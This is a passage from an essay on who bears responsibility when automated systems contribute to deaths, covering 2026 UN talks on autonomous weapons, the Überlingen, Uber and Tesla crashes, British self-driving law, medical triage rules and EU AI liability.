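Someone who releases a weapon in a crowded town, knowing that he can't control it, is to blame for the deaths because he released it. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, therefore goes too far when it asserts that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. But the person who released the weapon may be unable to explain to a family why it killed their son and not the man next to him.

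Governments disagree about when a person has to exercise this control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of United Nations talks asked them whether a person could sometimes exercise it indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. If so, a commander could satisfy the rule by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then letting the weapon select the specific targets.

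### The text of September 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with rules on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

Their Group of Governmental Experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a final report on 4 September 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report a week later, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed text defines the weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and requires "control and human judgment". It also covers measures on responsibility and accountability, and ways to reduce risk, including making sure that people can understand a weapon's likely effects. The experts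 deliberately left open whether any of this should become binding.

Earlier drafts show what the experts were arguing about. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. The text under discussion in March 2026 still stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026). In August the Red Cross welcomed a ban on using weapons when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited, and noted that the August draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (ICRC, 2026).

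Some of this was cut from the report. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also judged that the report didn't fully reflect the progress states had made, although it thought the report was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

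The wording on control also changed, from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey stated for the record that these words created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control. Russia also says it supports human control, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. So governments agreed on the phrase without agreeing on whether a soldier must be able to stop an attack.

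### For and against a treaty

In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China and eight others abstained. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's members start negotiating at their Review Conference in November.

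Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons think existing law is too general. It requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, but it doesn't specify how well they must understand a weapon that picks its own targets. The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for violations of the law and called for a treaty within a year.

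Russia argues that the laws of war already apply in full, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. The United States prefers non-binding guidelines and proposes taking five years to write them. Russia may be right that some autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, but that wouldn't settle who should be held responsible for a death. A rule against weapons with unpredictable effects would hardly affect a weapon whose users could demonstrate its benefits.

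The Review Conference opened on 16 November. Russia immediately blocked the agenda because it didn't want observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, to take part in the debate. Early on Saturday 21 November, the members agreed that the group of experts would continue to work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend what legal form it should take. The members did not commit to binding rules.

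Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners called it a delay and pointed out that more than 95 countries had supported a treaty during the conference. Those countries could try to negotiate one through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel wouldn't bind some of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

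### Who answers for a death in war?

Even when people make every decision, victims of war often get very little accountability. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The captain had only minutes to decide whether to fire. The ship's automated combat system, Aegis, correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but sailors under stress told him it was descending towards them.

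Relatives sued the US government and the companies that built Aegis. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, partly because the law doesn't let people sue the government over combat activities in wartime. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

Having more time doesn't guarantee a better decision. In August 2021, American forces followed a car through Kabul by drone for about eight hours and decided that its driver was planning a bombing. They killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. The Air Force's inspector general found errors but no violation of the law. The Pentagon punished nobody, but it publicly admitted the mistake and offered to compensate the family.

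Keeping a human in control makes it possible to find someone responsible, but it doesn't force an army to look for that person or tell the family what it finds. A treaty that required human control but not an investigation would not solve this problem.

### Two orders over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide above Überlingen, in southern Germany. Peter Nielsen, an air traffic controller at the Swiss company Skyguide, was handling both planes from Zurich. He was watching two workstations alone because his colleague was on a break, a practice managers tolerated at night. Technicians working on the radar system had switched off the visual collision warning. The main telephone line was also out, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

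Each aircraft carried a collision avoidance system called TCAS. The two systems coordinate so that one issues an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. Nielsen couldn't see these instructions on his screen.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | Nielsen tells the Russian crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend |
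| 29 | Nielsen tells the Russian crew to descend again |
| 0 | The aircraft collide while both are descending |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died, many of them Russian schoolchildren. The DHL pilots had followed the device's instructions, while the Russian pilots had followed the controller's.

German investigators reported in 2004 that Nielsen had noticed the danger too late and that the Russian crew had followed his instruction instead of the one from TCAS. They also blamed Skyguide's staffing and contradictory international rules about TCAS, some of which pilots could read as giving the controller priority. There had been a warning in January 2001, when two airliners nearly collided in Japan after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

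Nielsen died before he could answer in court. In February 2004 Vitaly Kaloyev, an architect who had lost his wife and both children, went to Nielsen's home near Zurich and stabbed him to death. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. Three received suspended prison sentences and the fourth received a fine. The court acquitted four other employees.

Kaloyev blamed Nielsen, who had given the order. Nielsen had made a mistake, but he had less than a minute to act. The managers had more control over the conditions that made the mistake likely, and months to change them. The court's verdict came closer to matching blame with control, but it was delivered three years after Nielsen was killed.

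The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, clarified the rules in 2003. If a controller and TCAS disagree, pilots must follow TCAS unless that would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports that he is following TCAS, the controller must not try to change the manoeuvre and is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft away from others that the manoeuvre affects. The controller becomes responsible again when the danger has passed.

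This is an unusually precise transfer of responsibility. It relieves the controller for exactly the period when he lacks both control and information, and everyone knows about the transfer beforehand. It also gives a machine priority over a person in an emergency, and hardly anyone objects. One reason is that everyone should live if both crews obey, so the device isn't choosing who dies. Its instruction is more like Brian's mortgage calculation than Adam's decision about his father.

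### The test driver in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if something went wrong.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the data on where she had been heading. When it finally detected the emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay Uber's engineers had added to avoid braking for false alarms. They had also disabled the emergency brake that Volvo had built into the car. Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show, was looking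 down for most of the last six seconds.

The investigators concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. They also criticised Uber for supervising its test drivers badly and doing nothing to keep them from growing complacent while watching a machine that usually worked. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. The next year, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

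Vasquez was only partly the "moral crumple zone" some people call her, because she could have seen Herzberg and braked, but was looking at her phone. The clinician with a ten-second veto has a much better excuse, because she might pay full attention and still learn nothing useful. Vasquez's case was unfair because only she was prosecuted, though Uber's engineers and managers had months to notice that the car would hesitate before braking and that its only safeguard was a bored employee.

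### One crash, two shares

A civil jury in Miami divided responsibility differently in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

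Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which prevented the system from braking. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

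Tesla said it would appeal. It first asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026.

The jury used these percentages to divide the damages, so they don't show that people can divide responsibility for a death in the same way. McGee's 67% doesn't mean that he would have been about 50% more to blame if he had made the same mistake in an older car. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay nearly five times as much in punitive damages as in compensation, which suggests that it didn't see Tesla as a minor contributor.

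Both cases involved a driver who looked away and a company that could have predicted it. Arizona prosecuted only the driver. The Florida jury held the company liable as well, because product liability law let it consider whether the company had made a defective product and failed to warn people about it. The victims' families can therefore get more from a civil case than from a criminal one, but a rich company may treat the damages as a cost of doing business.

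### Moving liability out of the driver's seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts from the view that people shouldn't be held responsible for how a car drives when they aren't driving it. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it is safe enough to drive without a human watching. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, then becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" and is responsible for how the car drives.

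The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, the user can't commit an offence through the way it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user must still be fit to drive and is responsible for duties such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the car asks the user to take over, this immunity lasts until the end of a set handover period. For cars without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties.

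A handover rule is fair only if it allows enough time for the handover. International rules for one type of automated motorway driving require the car, in most cases, to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it stops itself. A short deadline is much less dangerous when missing it leads to a safe result, as it does when the car stops. Under the ten-second veto in (C), the machine disconnects the patient if the clinician does nothing.

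The government can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation. It is a crime to give regulators false safety information or withhold relevant information, and the penalties are harsher if this leads to death or serious injury. Under an earlier law, insurers pay the victims of a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

This leaves nobody to blame if a car kills a pedestrian unpredictably and everyone has told the truth, and supporters of Sparrow could object to that. But the same would be true if a careful human driver killed the pedestrian. The family gets compensation quickly, and the company has to explain itself to a regulator that can take its cars off the road. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate accidents to prevent others, not to assign blame, an approach that has worked well in aviation.

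None of this protects someone using a system like Autopilot, which still needs a driver to watch the road. The government has planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to know how courts will treat a disputed handover.

### When doctors move a ventilator

Hospitals mostly leave these decisions to clinicians, though the law can be unclear about whether clinicians are allowed to make them. In March 2020 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, considered a case like that of the patient with a 20% chance. It concluded that saving someone else by stopping treatment the patient still needed would be unlawful, but that a doctor who did this conscientiously, using fair and transparent criteria, could expect the courts to be lenient.

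This puts the doctor in a similar position to Walzer's politician, who does something wrong for a good reason and has to hope that others will understand.

In 2022, Germany's parliament banned doctors from taking intensive care away from one patient to give it to another. For new patients, two experienced specialists had to agree on who was more likely to survive the current illness. A group of doctors challenged the law, and in 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down. The court held that the rules restricted doctors' professional freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to make them. German doctors are therefore uncertain again, as they were before the ban, about whether they may move intensive care from one patient to another.

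New York took the opposite approach early in the pandemic and gave hospitals and their staff broad immunity from lawsuits, including for many decisions caused by shortages. The state repealed the immunity in 2021 after complaints that it protected badly run nursing homes. Immunity spares a careful doctor from a trial, but it can also protect the manager who caused the shortage, and the family loses the chance to question either of them in court.

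### A formula for livers

Britain already uses a formula for some life-or-death medical choices. Since 2018, when a deceased donor's liver becomes available, a computer has scored many of the adults on the waiting list. The score estimates how much longer each person would live over the next five years with that liver than without it, and the patient with the largest gain usually gets the first offer. The most urgent patients are on a separate list.

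A transplant surgeon who is offered a donor liver for her patient has a limited time to accept or refuse it, but she can't give it to another hospital's patient. She is responsible for judging whether the liver suits her patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, is responsible for the formula for allocating livers, because it has to explain the formula and can change it.

Researchers and patients have criticised the scheme because it counts only five years of survival. A 30-year-old who would live for decades with a new liver gets no credit for any year after the fifth, so younger patients can wait longer than seems fair. Clinicians treating individual patients could not have discovered this, or corrected it for one patient without passing over another. But because the formula is public, outsiders could find the problem and ask the people who chose the formula to defend it.

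This is the closest real example of (D), and it is partly reassuring because patients know whom to question and there is time between deaths to improve the rule. It is an easier case than the ventilator, since refusing someone a liver doesn't take away anything he already has.

### Teaching a machine to choose like a medic

In March 2022, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to go further by announcing a programme called In the Moment. It aims to find out when people would trust an algorithm to make triage decisions that have no right answer and on which experienced medics disagree. DARPA planned to start with injuries in small military units and move on to mass casualties over about three and a half years, so the research would finish around 2026.

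The researchers try to identify what makes one medic trust another and then build an algorithm that chooses in a similar way. Hu, Ray and colleagues at the company Kitware described one attempt in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). They wrote 62 triage scenarios that test six attributes, such as fairness, risk aversion and the belief that people who caused an accident deserve less help. They then used prompts to make language models decide more like someone high or low in each attribute.

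DARPA tests whether medics would hand decisions to an algorithm whose choices resemble their own. This is useful to know, but medics may trust an algorithm without good reason. For example, a medic who unconsciously favours young soldiers may prefer a program that does the same. The research has used simulated casualties, and it doesn't settle who would be responsible if the algorithm let a real soldier die.

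A medic who chose the algorithm's values could more plausibly claim to control it than someone who bought it ready-made. But in a mass-casualty attack she wouldn't see the algorithm's individual choices, much like a commander who picks an area and lets an autonomous weapon find the targets.

### Oversight and compensation in Europe

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk. Makers must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, ignore its recommendations and stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

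These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and the second to AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

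Arrangement (C) would probably break these rules, because nobody can understand and override a recommendation about a dying patient in ten seconds. Arrangement (D) would be even harder to defend if nobody supervised the machine while it ran. Arrangement (B) could comply if the clinician had enough time and information to disagree. The Act doesn't apply to military systems, so it will require a European hospital to give a doctor control over a triage program, but it won't require an army to give an officer similar control over a target list.

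A separate directive on compensation covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for harm that a defect causes, even if they were careful. If a case is so technical that a victim would struggle to prove the defect, a court can presume the product was defective once the victim shows that this is likely.

The directive partly answers Matthias's example of the lift that learned to strand an executive. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, so a manufacturer can't avoid liability just by pointing out that the machine changed after leaving the factory. In many countries, though, the manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

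The directive also doesn't cover a patient's death when a triage program moves his ventilator as the hospital intended, because the program has no defect. His family may still want to know why the hospital adopted the rule, and they would have to ask the hospital's committee, not the manufacturer. The European Commission had proposed another directive to make it easier to sue people who were careless with AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

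### Who answers, and could they have stopped it?

The cases differ most in how much time people had to intervene and in whether the person held responsible was the one who could have prevented the death.

| Case | Who could intervene, and how long they had | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli target list, as officers described it | The approving officer, about 20 seconds | In principle the officer and his commanders |
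| Autonomous weapon | Possibly nobody after activation | In principle the commander |
| TCAS warning since 2003 | The pilots, about half a minute | The pilots, but not the controller during the manoeuvre |
| Uber test car | The test driver, a few seconds | The test driver in criminal law |
| Self-driving car under the British Act | The user, after a request to take over | The company, until the handover is complete |
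| British liver scheme | The surgeon, who can refuse the offer | The body that runs the scheme, for the rule |
| Triage program under EU rules | A trained overseer, with time to understand the case | The hospital and the overseer, and the manufacturer for defects |

Aviation comes closest to assigning responsibility to whoever has control. Its rules specify exactly when an air traffic controller's responsibility ends and resumes, and investigators look beyond the last person who touched the controls. The industry learned to do this from a disaster, and it helps that everyone involved wants the same result.

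For cars, British law similarly makes the company responsible for risks that only the company can reduce. The law is weakest when the car hands control back to the user. If a court accepts that a user who was reading a book could take over in a few seconds, the user will lose immunity just when they need it most.

The mismatch between control and accountability is largest in war. The officer who approves a target may have seconds and very little information, while the people who build the system, set its error rate and decide how fast to use it are much harder for a victim to hold accountable. American courts usually won't hear a claim against a manufacturer that followed the military's specifications. The text that governments agreed in September 2026 requires control and human judgment, but they haven't settled how much time a person should get to exercise either.

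In medicine, the person at the bedside usually has real control today, because few hospitals let a machine act on its own. Clinicians could lose that control without anyone deciding that they should. If a hospital gives them a triage program and then cuts staff until each clinician has only 20 seconds per patient, they will still sign the chart but have little time to check the program's advice. A family that wants to know who was responsible would have to ask about the staffing cuts as well as who signed the chart.
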